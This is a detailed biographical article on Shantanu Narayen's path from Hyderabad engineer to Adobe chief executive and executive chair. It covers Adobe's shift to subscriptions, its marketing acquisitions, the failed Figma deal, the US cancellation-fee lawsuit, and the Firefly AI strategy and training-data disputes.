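# Shantanu Narayen: career from Hyderabad engineer to Adobe's chief executive and executive chair

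## From Hyderabad to the top of Adobe, 1963 to 2007

Shantanu Narayen (born 27 May 1963) is an Indian-American engineer and executive who was chief executive of Adobe, the California software company, from December 2007 to December 2026, and also its chairman from 2017. He is now executive chair, so he leads the board and keeps a working role in the company alongside a separate chief executive. Adobe (2026) announced the change on 3 September 2026, effective 1 December, and named Anil Chakravarthy, who had run its marketing software and its worldwide sales to businesses, as his successor as chief executive.

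John Warnock and Charles Geschke, two researchers from Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, founded Adobe in 1982. Their first product was PostScript, a language that tells a printer how a page should look. Printer makers paid Adobe royalties to build it into their machines, and Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online business journal, credits it with making desktop publishing possible. Adobe released Photoshop, for editing photographs, in 1990. Acrobat followed in 1993 with its file format, PDF, which keeps a document's layout, fonts and colours the same on any computer. When Narayen arrived in January 1998, Adobe had long earned more from its programs than from printer royalties, which made up only about a fifth of its $912 million revenue in fiscal 1997.

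### An engineer by default

Narayen grew up in Hyderabad, in southern India, the younger of two sons. His mother taught American literature. His father, who had studied electrical engineering in Urbana, Illinois, ran an industrial plastics business. At Hyderabad Public School, Narayen captained the debating team, acted in plays and edited the magazine. He wanted to be a journalist. In an interview at Stanford's business school, he explained that he gave up the plan because conventional wisdom in India recognised two professions, engineering and medicine, and he hated the sight of blood (Luna, 2023). According to The CEO Magazine's *Meet Shantanu Narayen*, his parents talked him out of journalism.

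Narayen studied electronics engineering at Osmania University in Hyderabad, where the four-year program allowed only one elective. In 1984 he moved to Ohio for a master's in computer science at Bowling Green State University, which he completed in 1986. He earned an MBA from the Haas School of Business at Berkeley in 1993, studying at night while he worked at Apple. Most people then told him that someone with an MBA should move from engineering to product management, the recognised path to becoming a chief executive, but he liked engineering and stayed in it.

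His first employer in Silicon Valley was Measurex Automation Systems, a startup that made computer control systems for car and electronics manufacturers. (A 2007 profile in Knowledge at Wharton lists Apple first, but Narayen himself says he started at Measurex.) The startup did not do especially well financially, but he found that nobody in the Valley held this against him. In 1989 he joined Apple, where he held several senior posts over six years. The CEO Magazine credits him with a key role in Apple's turnaround, which is hard to believe because he left in 1995 and the recovery came after Steve Jobs returned in 1997. He remembers Apple for its scale, with his software going out to millions of people. He then moved to Silicon Graphics, a maker of powerful graphics workstations, as director of desktop and collaboration products.

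Narayen told the Stanford audience that he had learned at large companies how to plan for the upside and react to the downside. At a small one he learned never to take no for an answer, because a startup has to get past every obstacle. He said he still tried to manage Adobe that way, since people in big companies set artificial limits on their own aspirations.

### Pictra

In 1996 Narayen and a partner founded Pictra to let people share photographs over the internet. Photography was moving from film to digital, and people with digital pictures would want to show them to one another. Pictra raised a lot of money, which was easy to do during the internet boom. Fuji and Kodak, the two dominant film companies, became its partners.

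Pictra had no business model, which Narayen has said was clear within 12 to 14 months. He told his co-founder, who was the chief executive, that they should return the investors' money, but the co-founder wanted to keep going. Adobe had meanwhile considered buying Pictra but decided against it. Pictra's technology went to Fuji. Narayen thought Photoshop was a wonderful brand and that he could go and work for the company that owned it. He expected to spend about 18 months at Adobe and then start another company.

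Almost all of this comes from Narayen himself, some 25 years later, and the co-founder might tell it differently. In Narayen's version, he was the one who wanted to stop, and he calls Pictra the best thing that ever happened to him. It left him asking who would pay and for what, a question that came up again when Adobe had to decide how to charge for AI.

### The crisis of 1998

Adobe hired Narayen as vice president and general manager of its engineering technology group. Some profiles put him in charge of worldwide products from the start, but the official biography in Adobe's *Board of Directors* dates that promotion to January 1999. The group built the technology that Adobe's programs shared, so that colour, printing and user controls worked the same way in each and a customer who had learned one could learn another more easily. It had no product or profits of its own. Narayen found that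 the job let him see into every product in the company and required him to persuade people who did not report to him. He later called this "influence leadership" and recommended it to his own staff.

Seven months after Narayen joined Adobe, the company, in his words, "hit the wall". Customers in Japan were buying less because the economy there was weak. Hewlett-Packard had also begun to put a clone of PostScript into some of its laser printers, which reduced Adobe's royalties. In August Adobe warned investors of a bad quarter, announced job cuts and dismissed three executive vice presidents. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Bruce Chizen would now oversee all engineering and marketing. Chizen had a marketing background and had joined in 1994, when Adobe bought the publishing-software company Aldus. According to a press account quoted in Daring Fireball's *The Fish Rots From the Head*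 (2005), he turned Adobe's culture upside down that year, replacing the founders' "garage" habits with hierarchies and performance reviews.

Narayen recalled at Stanford that revenue "dropped precipitously" and that Adobe had to lay off 25 percent of the company. Adobe's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 1998, its annual report to the American securities regulator, contradicts both recollections. Revenue fell 2 percent, although profit dropped steeply, from $187 million to $105 million. Adobe reported cutting 364 jobs, which it described as a reduction of more than 10 percent. That was just under 14 percent of the 2,654 people it employed at the end of fiscal 1997. On the day the cuts were announced, Tech Monitor put the number at 240 to 300.

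Narayen's 25 percent may combine two rounds of cuts, though this is only a guess. Adobe made a second round in 1999, which the Dutch trade magazine Computable put at 250 jobs, or 9 percent of the staff. Together the two rounds come to a little over 600 people, nearly a quarter of the 1997 workforce. The accounts show that the 1998 cuts fell mainly on overheads, redundant marketing and two business units that Adobe was disposing of. Spending on research and development rose by 21 percent that year, largely because Adobe was hiring engineers, and the company ended fiscal 1998 with ten more employees than it had started with. The crisis was therefore much less dangerous for an engineer with no division to defend than it must have felt.

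It must still have felt dangerous, because a competitor tried to buy the company that same month. Quark, a private Denver firm, sold QuarkXPress, the leading professional page-layout program. On 25 August it announced an unsolicited offer for Adobe, whose shares were just above their lowest point in a year, according to CBS News' *Adobe Rebuffs Quark Bid*. Adobe refused to talk. Three weeks later Quark gave up, unwilling to pay for a long legal fight, according to Los Angeles Times' *Quark Drops Attempt to Acquire Adobe* (1998).

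### InDesign and the engineering job

Chizen wanted to organise Adobe by function, with engineers in one reporting line and marketers in another, to break up what Narayen calls the "fiefdoms" of the old divisions. Narayen was the newest manager and thought he would probably lose his job. Instead, Chizen asked him to run engineering for the group building InDesign, a page-layout program written from scratch to compete with QuarkXPress. Narayen says he accepted because the company needed the work done, and that people too often ask first whether a job is good for their career.

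Shortly before December, Chizen came back to Narayen. Chizen had five engineering managers and five marketing managers reporting to him, and he wanted to change how engineering was arranged. Narayen expected one of the other four engineering managers, who had perhaps 75 years of experience between them, to get the work. Instead, Chizen offered him all of Adobe's engineering. Narayen accepted and told Chizen that in time he also wanted to run product management and conceive products.

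Narayen tells this as a story about taking the hard assignment, doing it well and earning the next one, but the dates complicate it a little. Adobe's annual report of February 1999 lists all the company's programs, and InDesign is not among them, so Chizen promoted him before customers had judged the product. Chizen must have been judging how Narayen ran the engineers. Although people had told Narayen to get out of engineering, Chizen also needed an engineer to work with him. In *How Adobe is leveraging AI*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, Narayen described Chizen as a sales and marketing man whom he was lucky enough to complement.

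InDesign took longer to establish itself. When Adobe charged registered users $99 for version 1.5, a CreativePro columnist asked in *The Quarkification of Adobe?* whether the company now thought it was Quark, which was notorious for how it treated customers. In *For Position Only*, a column for designers, Dennis (2000) thought many designers would drift to InDesign because it worked with the other Adobe programs they already used, but she called the contest "fierce and far from finished". By 2007 Narayen described InDesign as the centre of Adobe's professional page layout business.

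### From products to the whole company

In January 1999 Adobe made Narayen senior vice president for worldwide products. The following month's annual report did not list him among the company's seven executive officers. Chizen became chief executive in 2000. In March 2001 Narayen was promoted to executive vice president for worldwide product marketing and development. The job gave him what he had asked Chizen for, a say in which products Adobe made and how it presented them to customers, as well as control of the engineers who wrote them.

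Adobe recovered well in these years. Its revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2004 was $423 million, up 43 percent on the year before. In January 2005 it promoted Narayen to president and chief operating officer, adding sales to his responsibility for developing and marketing its software for creative professionals, consumers and businesses. According to Computable, Chizen explained that Narayen had already spent three years helping him run Adobe from day to day, and that he himself now wanted to concentrate on long-term strategy.

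Narayen's largest job as second in command was the 2005 purchase of Macromedia, which he and Chizen led together. Macromedia, a longtime competitor, made Dreamweaver, for building websites, and Flash, which played animation and video inside a web browser. Adobe was already strong in tools for making pictures and documents, and now it also owned the software that played much of the web's video. Narayen said in 2007 that the Flash player was on about 98 percent of the world's internet-connected desktop computers. Because Adobe sold the tools and controlled the player, it could hope to set the standard for a new kind of web application. Microsoft evidently saw the same opportunity, and in April 2007 it unveiled a rival to Flash called Silverlight.

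The deal was a risk for Narayen personally. He had begun to think that Adobe was grooming him for the top job, and Macromedia's chief executive perhaps wanted it too. The deal also left him with overlapping products and projects. Adobe now owned both Dreamweaver and its own GoLive for making web pages, and the two companies' separate efforts to run web applications outside the browser became a single project, Apollo. The main test of the merger was Creative Suite 3, which combined programs from both companies in one package. Adobe announced it in March 2007 as the largest release in its history. Narayen told Knowledge at Wharton that customers were "blown away" by how well the parts worked together, though as the executive in charge he had reason to praise it.

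He conceded that Adobe might have talked about the suite too early, some nine months before it was due, because customers who know that a new version is coming put off buying the current one. Adobe sold its programs under perpetual licences, which let customers pay once to use one version indefinitely and choose whether to buy later upgrades. Adobe therefore had to sell each new version afresh.

On 12 November 2007 Adobe announced that Narayen would become chief executive on 1 December. He was 44 and had been at the company for just under ten years. The press release, reproduced by CreativePro as *Adobe Names Shantanu Narayen Chief Executive Officer*, presents the change as a planned succession. Chizen was to stay on the board until the spring and advise the company until the end of fiscal 2008. Narayen told Hoffman that the appointment surprised him and that he had never plotted to get the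 job. His surprise is harder to believe than his lack of plotting, because he had been running Adobe's daily operations for almost three years and acknowledged at Stanford that at some point it had become clear he was a candidate. On the day of the announcement, Adobe told investors it was aiming for revenue growth of about 13 percent in his first year.

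## Moving Adobe to subscriptions and into marketing software

In fiscal 2008, Narayen's first year as chief executive, Adobe's revenue grew 13 percent to $3.58 billion. He has since joked that he thought the job was easy. The financial crisis that autumn had little effect on the year's figures because Adobe's fiscal year ends around the end of November, but it came just as Adobe was putting Creative Suite 4 on sale.

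### The upgrade that customers could skip

A designer who owned Creative Suite 3 under a perpetual licence could keep using it through the recession without paying Adobe any more, and many did. In fiscal 2009 revenue from creative software fell 18 percent, which Adobe attributed to weak adoption of the new version. Revenue from Photoshop sold separately fell 27 percent. Average prices hardly moved, so revenue fell because customers bought fewer copies. The Register's *Adobe profit, sales fall in Q4* (December 2009) described customers shying away from upgrades to Acrobat and Flash as well. Net income fell from $872 million to $387 million, because most of a software company's costs are salaries. Adobe cut about 600 jobs in December 2008 and announced another 680 cuts a year later.

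Narayen told his Stanford audience that revenue dropped 25 percent, but annual revenue fell 18 percent, from $3,580 million to $2,946 million. He may have been thinking of quarterly revenue, which fell 24 percent, from $915.3 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2008 to $697.5 million in the third quarter of fiscal 2009 (Adobe 2009).

Narayen now calls the old business model archaic. He has said, with hindsight, that Adobe would not have decided it needed a fundamental change without the recession. Customers can still cut their spending on subscriptions in a recession. At Omniture, a subscription business that Adobe bought in October 2009, customer retention was only beginning to stabilise at the end of that year. But subscribers have to cancel to save money, while owners of perpetual licences can keep using their software without buying an upgrade.

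### Flash and Apple

Adobe also hoped in these years to get Flash, already on nearly every desktop computer, onto phones. In May 2008 it announced that it would stop charging device makers certain licence fees for Flash, expecting to earn the money back by selling tools and services. Adobe lost the fee income before those sales could replace it. Revenue in the division responsible for Flash fell 22 percent in fiscal 2009.

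Apple had kept Flash off the iPhone from the start. In April 2010 it also barred iPhone apps converted from other formats, just as Adobe was about to release a tool for converting Flash projects. Steve Jobs then published an open letter, *Thoughts on Flash*, calling Flash closed, insecure, hard on batteries and unsuited to touchscreens. In a Wall Street Journal interview the same day, Narayen called Jobs's technical objections a smokescreen and argued that developers should be able to write a program once and run it on many devices.

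Apple relaxed its rule on conversion tools that September but never allowed the Flash player on the iPhone. In November 2011 Adobe stopped developing the player for mobile browsers, and it retired Flash altogether at the end of 2020. Web standards, which Adobe had named as a possible competitor in its annual report for fiscal 2009, had taken over most of what Flash did.

When a Stanford student brought up the quarrel in 2023, Narayen called Apple "a very good partner" and said Adobe delivered most of its flagship products on Apple's systems. He said that partnerships last when both sides make money, and that Adobe had made mistakes when it considered how a deal would benefit Adobe but not whether the deal was equally good for the partner. In Luna's transcript he does not apply this to Flash, but it fits that dispute. Flash would have helped developers write programs that ran equally well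 on rival platforms, and Apple had little reason to want that.

### Creative Cloud

Adobe launched Creative Cloud on 11 May 2012 as an alternative to buying the new Creative Suite 6. Subscribers got the programs in the suite, online storage and new features as Adobe finished them. According to Engadget's *Adobe Creative Cloud rolls out today* (2012), an individual paid $49.99 a month with an annual commitment, or $74.99 for a plan they could cancel at any time. The Master Collection, the largest version of the suite, cost $2,599 to buy outright.

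At those prices, the subscription was a good offer for new customers. Their monthly payments took 52 months to add up to the purchase price of the suite. Compared with buying the suite and paying for an upgrade every two years, subscribing stayed cheaper for about seven years.

Adobe's existing customers had already paid the large price, so their alternative to subscribing was a paid upgrade. Imaging Resource's *Adobe launches Creative Suite 6, including Photoshop CS6* (2012) listed the Master Collection upgrade at $525, which subscription payments exceeded in the 11th month. An owner who upgraded every two years had been paying the equivalent of about $22 a month, and one who skipped every other version about $11. Adobe offered owners of Creative Suite 3 or later an introductory price of $29.99 a month, according to Photography Bay (2012). At that price, subscription payments took several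 months longer to exceed the cost of the upgrade.

For a year, customers could either buy Creative Suite or subscribe to Creative Cloud. In May 2013, Adobe announced at its annual conference that Creative Suite 6 would be the last version. The company would keep selling it, but anyone who wanted newer versions of the programs would have to subscribe.

Tens of thousands of people signed a Change.org petition asking Adobe to drop the compulsory subscription. Photographers who used only Photoshop did not want to pay for a dozen other programs, and people who had saved money by skipping upgrades could no longer do so. Many also disliked that their tools would stop working when they stopped paying. In 2026, according to an Adobe help page, former customers could access their files after a free trial period but still could not edit them without a subscription.

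Narayen likes to say that the petition was to fire him. He says he dealt with the critics by trying to work out which objections were well-intentioned, because Adobe had to address those, and which came from fear, about which it could do little. Adobe's most useful response was a plan for photographers, introduced in the autumn of 2013, which offered Photoshop and Lightroom, its program for organising and adjusting photographs, for $9.99 a month.

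The change also altered how he saw his own job. As chief operating officer he had kept everything running, which he calls "road building". He thinks he was better at that than at "flag planting", or telling people where the company was going. Moving thousands of employees to a business model that would at first make the results look worse required a lot of flag planting.

### Why revenue fell first

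When Adobe sold a perpetual licence, it could record the revenue as soon as it delivered the software. It records subscription revenue evenly over the period the customer pays for.

Suppose 1,000 new customers buy the Master Collection on the first day of each year, and Adobe keeps the full price. It records $2.6 million in revenue every year. If the same customers subscribe instead, it records only $0.6 million in the first year. If nobody cancels, revenue rises to $1.2 million in the second year, when another 1,000 subscribers join, and reaches $3 million in the fifth, more than Adobe would make from licences that year. If a recession then begins and no new customers come in the sixth year, Adobe's only licence revenue is from upgrades, while subscriptions still bring in $3 million, minus any cancellations.

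The actual change was gentler because customers switched to subscriptions gradually and Adobe had other businesses. In fiscal 2008, 95 percent of its revenue came from product sales. Its annual reports show how quickly subscriptions replaced those sales.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Share from subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $4.22 billion | 11% |
| 2012 | $4.40 billion | 15% |
| 2013 | $4.06 billion | 28% |
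| 2014 | $4.15 billion | 50% |
| 2015 | $4.80 billion | 67% |
| 2016 | $5.85 billion | 78% |
| 2017 | $7.30 billion | 84% |
| 2025 | $23.77 billion | 96% |

Revenue fell 8 percent in fiscal 2013, less than half the percentage drop during the recession, and passed its fiscal 2012 level in fiscal 2015. Net income fell more sharply, from $833 million in fiscal 2012 to $290 million in 2013 and $268 million in 2014, and did not fully recover until fiscal 2016.

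Investors needed a way to distinguish this fall in revenue from an ordinary decline. Adobe gave them the number of Creative Cloud subscriptions, which rose from 326,000 at the end of fiscal 2012 to 1.44 million a year later, and annualized recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. In the example above, the first 1,000 subscribers add $600,000 to ARR on the day they join, although Adobe will record only $50,000 of revenue from them that month. ARR therefore rises while revenue is still falling, but it is a reliable guide to future revenue only if Adobe keeps its subscribers. Adobe (2026) reported total ARR of $27.10 billion in its filing for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, when subscriptions supplied 97 percent of revenue.

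The 2020 recession tested the subscription model. Adobe's revenue grew 15 percent that year, whereas it had fallen 18 percent in 2009. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of subscriptions, because the pandemic pushed work and shopping online and so increased demand for Adobe's software. Still, the company no longer had to persuade each customer to buy again during a slump.

### Omniture and the marketing business

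Narayen began moving Adobe into marketing software before he moved it to subscriptions. On 15 September 2009, Adobe reported a 21 percent fall in quarterly revenue and announced that it would buy Omniture, a company in Orem, Utah, for about $1.8 billion. The price was more than half of Adobe's annual revenue, and by the end of the fiscal year the company's long-term debt had risen from $350 million to $1 billion.

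Omniture sold web analytics. Its customers put a small piece of code on each page of their websites to record which pages visitors opened, what they clicked and whether they bought anything. Omniture ran the service on its own computers and charged by subscription, with extra fees for customers whose traffic exceeded the amount in their contracts. Buying Omniture gave Adobe a sizeable subscription business nearly three years before Creative Cloud.

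Adobe joined the two because its customers made things to get a response. A retailer's designers might produce two versions of an advertisement in Photoshop, but they could not use Photoshop to find out which one sold more shoes. Adobe planned to build Omniture's measurement into its creative tools so that customers could see what worked and change it. Narayen described a broader ambition at Stanford. Whenever a person deals with a business online, he wants Adobe software to have had some part in the website, the email campaign or the analysis behind it.

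Marketing departments also have their own budgets and sign large contracts, so selling to them could help Adobe grow without finding more designers. But these buyers were different from the designers Adobe knew, and Google gave away its own analytics program.

Adobe filled in the steps between making an advertisement and measuring it mostly by buying companies. In 2010 it paid about $240 million for Day Software, which made software for managing large websites. In 2013 it paid about $600 million for Neolane, whose software ran email and other campaigns. In 2018 it bought Magento, whose software runs online shops, for $1.68 billion, and Marketo for $4.75 billion. Marketo helps companies that sell to other companies keep track of possible customers. Adobe bought Workfront, which organises marketing teams' work, for $1.5 billion in 2020. The latest purchase, completed in April 2026 for about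 $1.9 billion, was Semrush, which helps businesses appear in search results and AI chatbots' answers. Semrush added about $480 million in annual recurring revenue.

Narayen told the Stanford students that he used to feel bad when Adobe acquired something people thought it should have created, but he no longer minded. He also said he preferred to leave a newly acquired company alone for a while, since Adobe had bought it for something Adobe did not have.

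Adobe's marketing software business, now known as customer experience, brought in $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the company's total revenue. It is hard to tell how much the business gains from being in the same company as Photoshop, since a customer can use Marketo without employing any designers. At the start of fiscal 2026, Adobe combined its creative, document and marketing businesses into one segment for financial reporting, saying that it now sold and developed them together. Narayen had wanted this since 2009, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the marketing business contributes.

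### Chairman as well as chief executive

In January 2017 the board elected Narayen chairman, a post the founders, Warnock and Geschke, had shared since 1997. Both remained directors. By then Adobe's revenue was at a record and its move to subscriptions was largely complete.

Combining the two jobs is common in the United States, but it means that the chief executive normally runs the meetings and sets the agenda of the board that hires him, sets his pay and can dismiss him. Companies that combine the roles therefore usually have a lead independent director, whom the other independent directors choose. This director leads the meetings that the chief executive does not attend, helps to set the agenda, passes on the directors' concerns and is available to large shareholders. The role matters most when the board is discussing the chief executive himself. When the board began looking for Narayen's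 successor in March 2026, Adobe (2026) announced that Frank Calderoni, its lead independent director, would chair the search committee.

### Figma

Narayen's largest attempted acquisition, of Figma, failed. Figma's program for designing apps and websites runs in a web browser and lets several people work on the same design at once. Adobe's competing program, XD, was less popular. In September 2022 Adobe agreed to buy Figma for about $20 billion, half in cash and half in shares. Figma expected to end that year with a little over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, so the price was roughly 50 times that amount. Adobe's shares fell 17 percent the day it announced the deal.

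Regulators in Britain and the European Union objected because they thought Figma was already the stronger competitor in app design and might, if it stayed independent, grow into a rival to Photoshop and Illustrator. The high price gave some support to this view. Adobe replied that it and Figma hardly competed. On 18 December 2023 the two companies abandoned the deal, saying they disagreed with the regulators but saw no clear path to approval. Adobe paid Figma the $1 billion termination fee in their contract.

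Some shareholders sued, alleging that Adobe and its officers had misled them in 2021 and 2022 about how serious a threat Figma was. A federal court dismissed the main case in March 2025 and later refused to let the plaintiff amend it. When Adobe filed its accounts for the quarter ending in May 2026, the plaintiff was appealing, and several related suits brought on the company's behalf against Narayen and other officers and directors were on hold. Adobe disputes all the allegations.

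### The cost of cancelling

With subscriptions, Adobe no longer had to sell customers each upgrade, but its income now depended on keeping subscribers. In June 2024 the US government sued Adobe over how it kept them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, had investigated for two years and referred the case to the Justice Department. The suit did not name Narayen, but it named two other executives, David Wadhwani, who ran the creative and document business, and Maninder Sawhney, who worked on online sales.

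The dispute was over the plan Adobe presented first, an annual commitment with monthly payments. *U.S. Sues Adobe Over Subscriptions* (2024) quotes the commission's summary.

According to *U.S. Sues Adobe Over Subscriptions*, Adobe selected this plan for customers by default and showed the monthly price prominently, but buried the fee for leaving early, which was half of the remaining payments. At the 2012 launch prices, someone who left after four months would have paid $200 in subscriptions and a $200 cancellation fee. Four months on the flexible plan would have cost $300.

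The complaint also described a cancellation process full of unnecessary steps, delays and offers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint Against Adobe and Two Adobe Executives*, Adobe used the fee as "a powerful retention tool".

Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, replied in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that the terms were transparent and cancelling was simple. The following month, according to PPC Land, the company added that early termination fees made up less than 0.5 percent of its revenue. This does not fully address the accusation, because if the fee persuaded people to stay, Adobe would benefit mainly from the subscriptions they kept paying for.

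The court refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, and the two sides settled in March 2026 without a trial. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations*, Adobe would pay $75 million in civil penalties and provide $75 million of free services. It would also have to make cancelling easy and disclose the fee, and how the fee is calculated, before customers sign up. Adobe (2026) denied wrongdoing and said it had already simplified signing up and cancelling.

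Adobe has since emailed eligible American customers offering them two free months. Customers qualify if they subscribed to a Creative Cloud program between January 2019 and July 2025 and paid a termination fee that made their annual plan more expensive than the flexible plan would have been. Former customers have until the end of 2027 to claim the free months.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into the fee on 19 March 2026, less than a week after the American settlement (*Adobe*, 2026). In May, a law firm filed a class action in Canada over Adobe's subscription practices (Silvestre, *Canadians could be part of a class-action lawsuit against Adobe*, 2026).

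## How AI came to shape Adobe's strategy

Adobe's programs had AI features for more than a decade before AI became the centre of the company's strategy. In 2010 Adobe added Content-Aware Fill to Photoshop. When a photographer deleted a lamp post from a picture, the program could fill the gap with matching pieces of sky or wall from elsewhere in the picture. More such features followed, and in November 2016 Adobe gave them a common brand, Sensei. The brand also covered features in Adobe's marketing software, such as warning a retailer about an unusual drop in sales. Adobe did not sell Sensei separately but included it in programs customers already paid for.

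In 2022 several companies released systems that generated images from text, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Adobe introduced its own family of generative AI models, Firefly, on 21 March 2023. People could try it on a website without owning Photoshop. Two months later Adobe added it to Photoshop as Generative Fill, which let users select part of a photograph and type a description of what should replace it.

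Narayen played down how much generative AI changed for Adobe when he spoke at Stanford that spring. In Luna's transcript, he cites Content-Aware Fill as proof that AI was not new to the company and calls generative AI "just a different kind of magic". But Content-Aware Fill needed only the photograph the customer had opened. Firefly could draw a lamp post without a source photograph because Adobe had trained it on many pictures by other people, who might object to that use. Every picture Firefly made also used computing power that Adobe had to pay for.

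### The plan for Firefly

Adobe said it trained the first Firefly model on images from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for photographs and illustrations, and on openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. Narayen told the Stanford students that Adobe had left out work from Behance, a site where tens of millions of people show their creative work, even though Adobe owns it.

The licences let Adobe describe Firefly's output as "commercially safe", meaning that businesses could use it without infringing copyright. In June 2023 Adobe backed this claim with an indemnity, under which it would take on the claim if someone sued a business customer over an eligible Firefly image. Customers' lawyers then had less need to decide whether Adobe was right about its training data, because Adobe would bear much of the cost if it was wrong.

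Adobe could also sell a business its own version of the model. At Stanford, Narayen gave the example of Disney, which might have a private model trained on its own pictures and Adobe's licensed ones. Adobe later sold such custom models, and in October 2025 it announced Firefly Foundry, which trains a more extensive private model on a film studio's characters, sets and props or a retailer's products. In Adobe's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), David Wadhwani, who ran the creative business, described a media company that was paying about $10 million a year for Adobe's creative programs. After six months of talks, it agreed to pay about $7 million more for Foundry and Firefly Services, which automates the production of images and video. Wadhwani presumably chose one of the better deals to describe to investors.

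For everyone else, Adobe put Firefly inside the programs they already used. Narayen argued at Stanford that generative AI would "augment human ingenuity and not replace it", at least during his working life. He had recently discussed this with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Narayen thought companies that understood the complete workflow would win, in driverless cars as much as in art. He expected very few people to describe an idea fully and accept whatever the AI produced. Most would want help getting started, as he had when announcing his grandson's birth, and would then edit the result. Adobe already sold the programs they would use for that editing.

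Adobe's *Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It reported that about 35 percent of Photoshop's monthly users and 30 percent of Lightroom's were using generative features two years after Firefly appeared. That is quick adoption for a professional tool, and it means people were combining generated material with ordinary editing. The figures leave out anyone who made a picture in Midjourney or ChatGPT and never opened Photoshop.

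Narayen said Pictra had taught him that a company needs a way to make money from its technology. To make money from AI, Adobe combined its existing subscriptions with generative credits, the units it uses to measure AI use. Each subscription includes some credits. Generating video uses more credits than generating a still image, and some models use more than others. Customers who need more can buy extra credits or move to a more expensive plan.

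Adobe launched two new Firefly plans in February 2025. The cheaper one cost $9.99 a month and included 2,000 credits, enough for 20 five-second video clips at about 50 cents each, including any the customer discarded. The other cost $29.99 a month and covered 70 clips. Credits protect Adobe from customers who use a lot of computing power for a fixed price, but they also make bills harder to predict. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands* that customers may no longer be able to tell from a plan's price what they will end up paying.

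### Where the training pictures came from

Adobe's claim to have licensed its training data rests mainly on the terms that photographers accepted to sell pictures through Adobe Stock. Adobe read those terms as permission to train AI on the pictures. In 2023, some contributors complained that they had never knowingly agreed to help build a competitor and that they could not opt out. Adobe began paying contributors a bonus that September.

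In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Firefly's training data had included pictures made by other AI systems, including Midjourney. Adobe said they made up about 5 percent of the data. The pictures came from Adobe Stock, which accepted AI-generated work from contributors. Adobe replied that it moderated all submissions to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

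The reply dealt with what the pictures showed, but the problem was how they had been made. Midjourney had trained its models on pictures from the internet without asking the artists. Someone could generate a picture with Midjourney, upload it to Adobe Stock and license it to Adobe. Adobe could then truthfully say it had the supplier's permission, even though the artists whose work had trained Midjourney had given none. A small part of Firefly's training therefore depended indirectly on the use of artists' work without permission, the practice Adobe's marketing contrasted Firefly with. Adobe still calls its own models commercially safe, and the indemnity gives business customers a reason to accept this whatever they think of the ethics.

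In December 2025, Elizabeth Lyon, an Oregon writer of guides for authors, filed a proposed class action in California over a different Adobe model. This was SlimLM, a small language model for working with documents on phones. Adobe's researchers had said in their paper that they trained it on SlimPajama, a public collection of text that another company had assembled. Lyon alleged that SlimPajama contained pirated books, including hers, because it derived from an earlier collection that included a notorious set called Books3. The complaint does not contradict what Adobe says about Firefly's pictures, but it suggests that Adobe's care over training data may not have extended to all its research.

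### The terms of use

At Stanford, Narayen also said that a company should be clear with its customers about the lines it would not cross, and that bad things happen to companies that are ambiguous. Adobe ran into this problem in early June 2024, when customers who opened its programs had to accept revised terms of use before they could continue. The terms said that Adobe might access their content "through both automated and manual methods".

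Many customers took this to mean that Adobe would train AI on their work. Some worked under confidentiality agreements and wondered whether they could still use Photoshop for unreleased films or products. Their suspicion was understandable because Adobe now had a use for their pictures, and they could not refuse the terms without losing access to the software.

Adobe replied that it had never trained Firefly on customers' work and that the passage was mainly about checking material on its servers for illegal content, such as images of child abuse. It published new terms on 18 June, in which it promised not to train generative AI on customers' content unless they had submitted it to Adobe Stock. The protest had led Adobe to put into its contract a promise it had previously made in public statements. The government had sued Adobe over cancellation fees on 17 June.

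### What artists objected to

Narayen had added to some customers' discontent a few weeks earlier, in a May 2024 interview with The Verge. He said there were "way more stories that people want to tell than skills" to tell them with the soul and emotion they wanted. A PetaPixel opinion article, *Adobe’s CEO is Just Not on the Same Wavelength as Artists*, questioned what soul or emotion generative AI could have.

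The question is a little unfair to Narayen, who was talking about the feelings of the person with the story. PetaPixel's more serious, underlying objection is that artists put something of themselves into a picture through the many decisions they make, while a person who types a request leaves most of those decisions to a model trained on other people's art. On this view, skill is part of what the artist has to say, and Adobe cannot supply it separately. PetaPixel also complained that when Narayen spoke of making people better at creative work, he seemed to mean that they would produce more.

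The article contrasted Adobe with OpenAI and Google, which had no comparable history of selling tools to artists. Adobe was selling photographers tools to make their pictures while developing a product that could make some photographers unnecessary. In a Washington Post interview that March, Narayen had avoided a direct answer when asked what he would tell customers who feared this. He said creative people who used AI would potentially replace those who did not.

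Narayen has repeated the point elsewhere, and it is in tension with his promise that AI will not replace human ingenuity. Both can be true of a profession as a whole, even if some illustrators lose work to colleagues who use Firefly. In the Masters of Scale interview, he predicted that AI would disrupt some jobs and create many more, as he believes earlier technologies did, and would mostly take over "grunt work". He also made the commercial argument that if Adobe did not offer these tools, somebody else would, and Adobe would be the company disrupted. This is probably his best argument, although it does not help illustrators who lose work.

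Umoh (2026), in *Adobe faces an AI-era test*, reports that some creative users still question how Adobe trained Firefly and whether it will lower the value of their work. Narayen returned to the subject in April 2026, in his last keynote as chief executive at Adobe Summit, the company's marketing conference. "Tools don't create; people do," he said, according to Kerravala (2026), in *Five takeaways from CEO Shantanu Narayen’s final keynote at Adobe Summit*. Huang joined him on stage and argued that demand for radiologists had risen after AI learned to read scans. Radiology may be a poor guide to illustration, because a hospital still needs a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and illustration has no similar requirement.

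### Content provenance

Narayen's main cause in AI policy has been content provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was made or edited. Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times and Twitter in November 2019, more than three years before Firefly. The company had a reason to care about the issue because people had long used "photoshop" as a verb for faking a picture.

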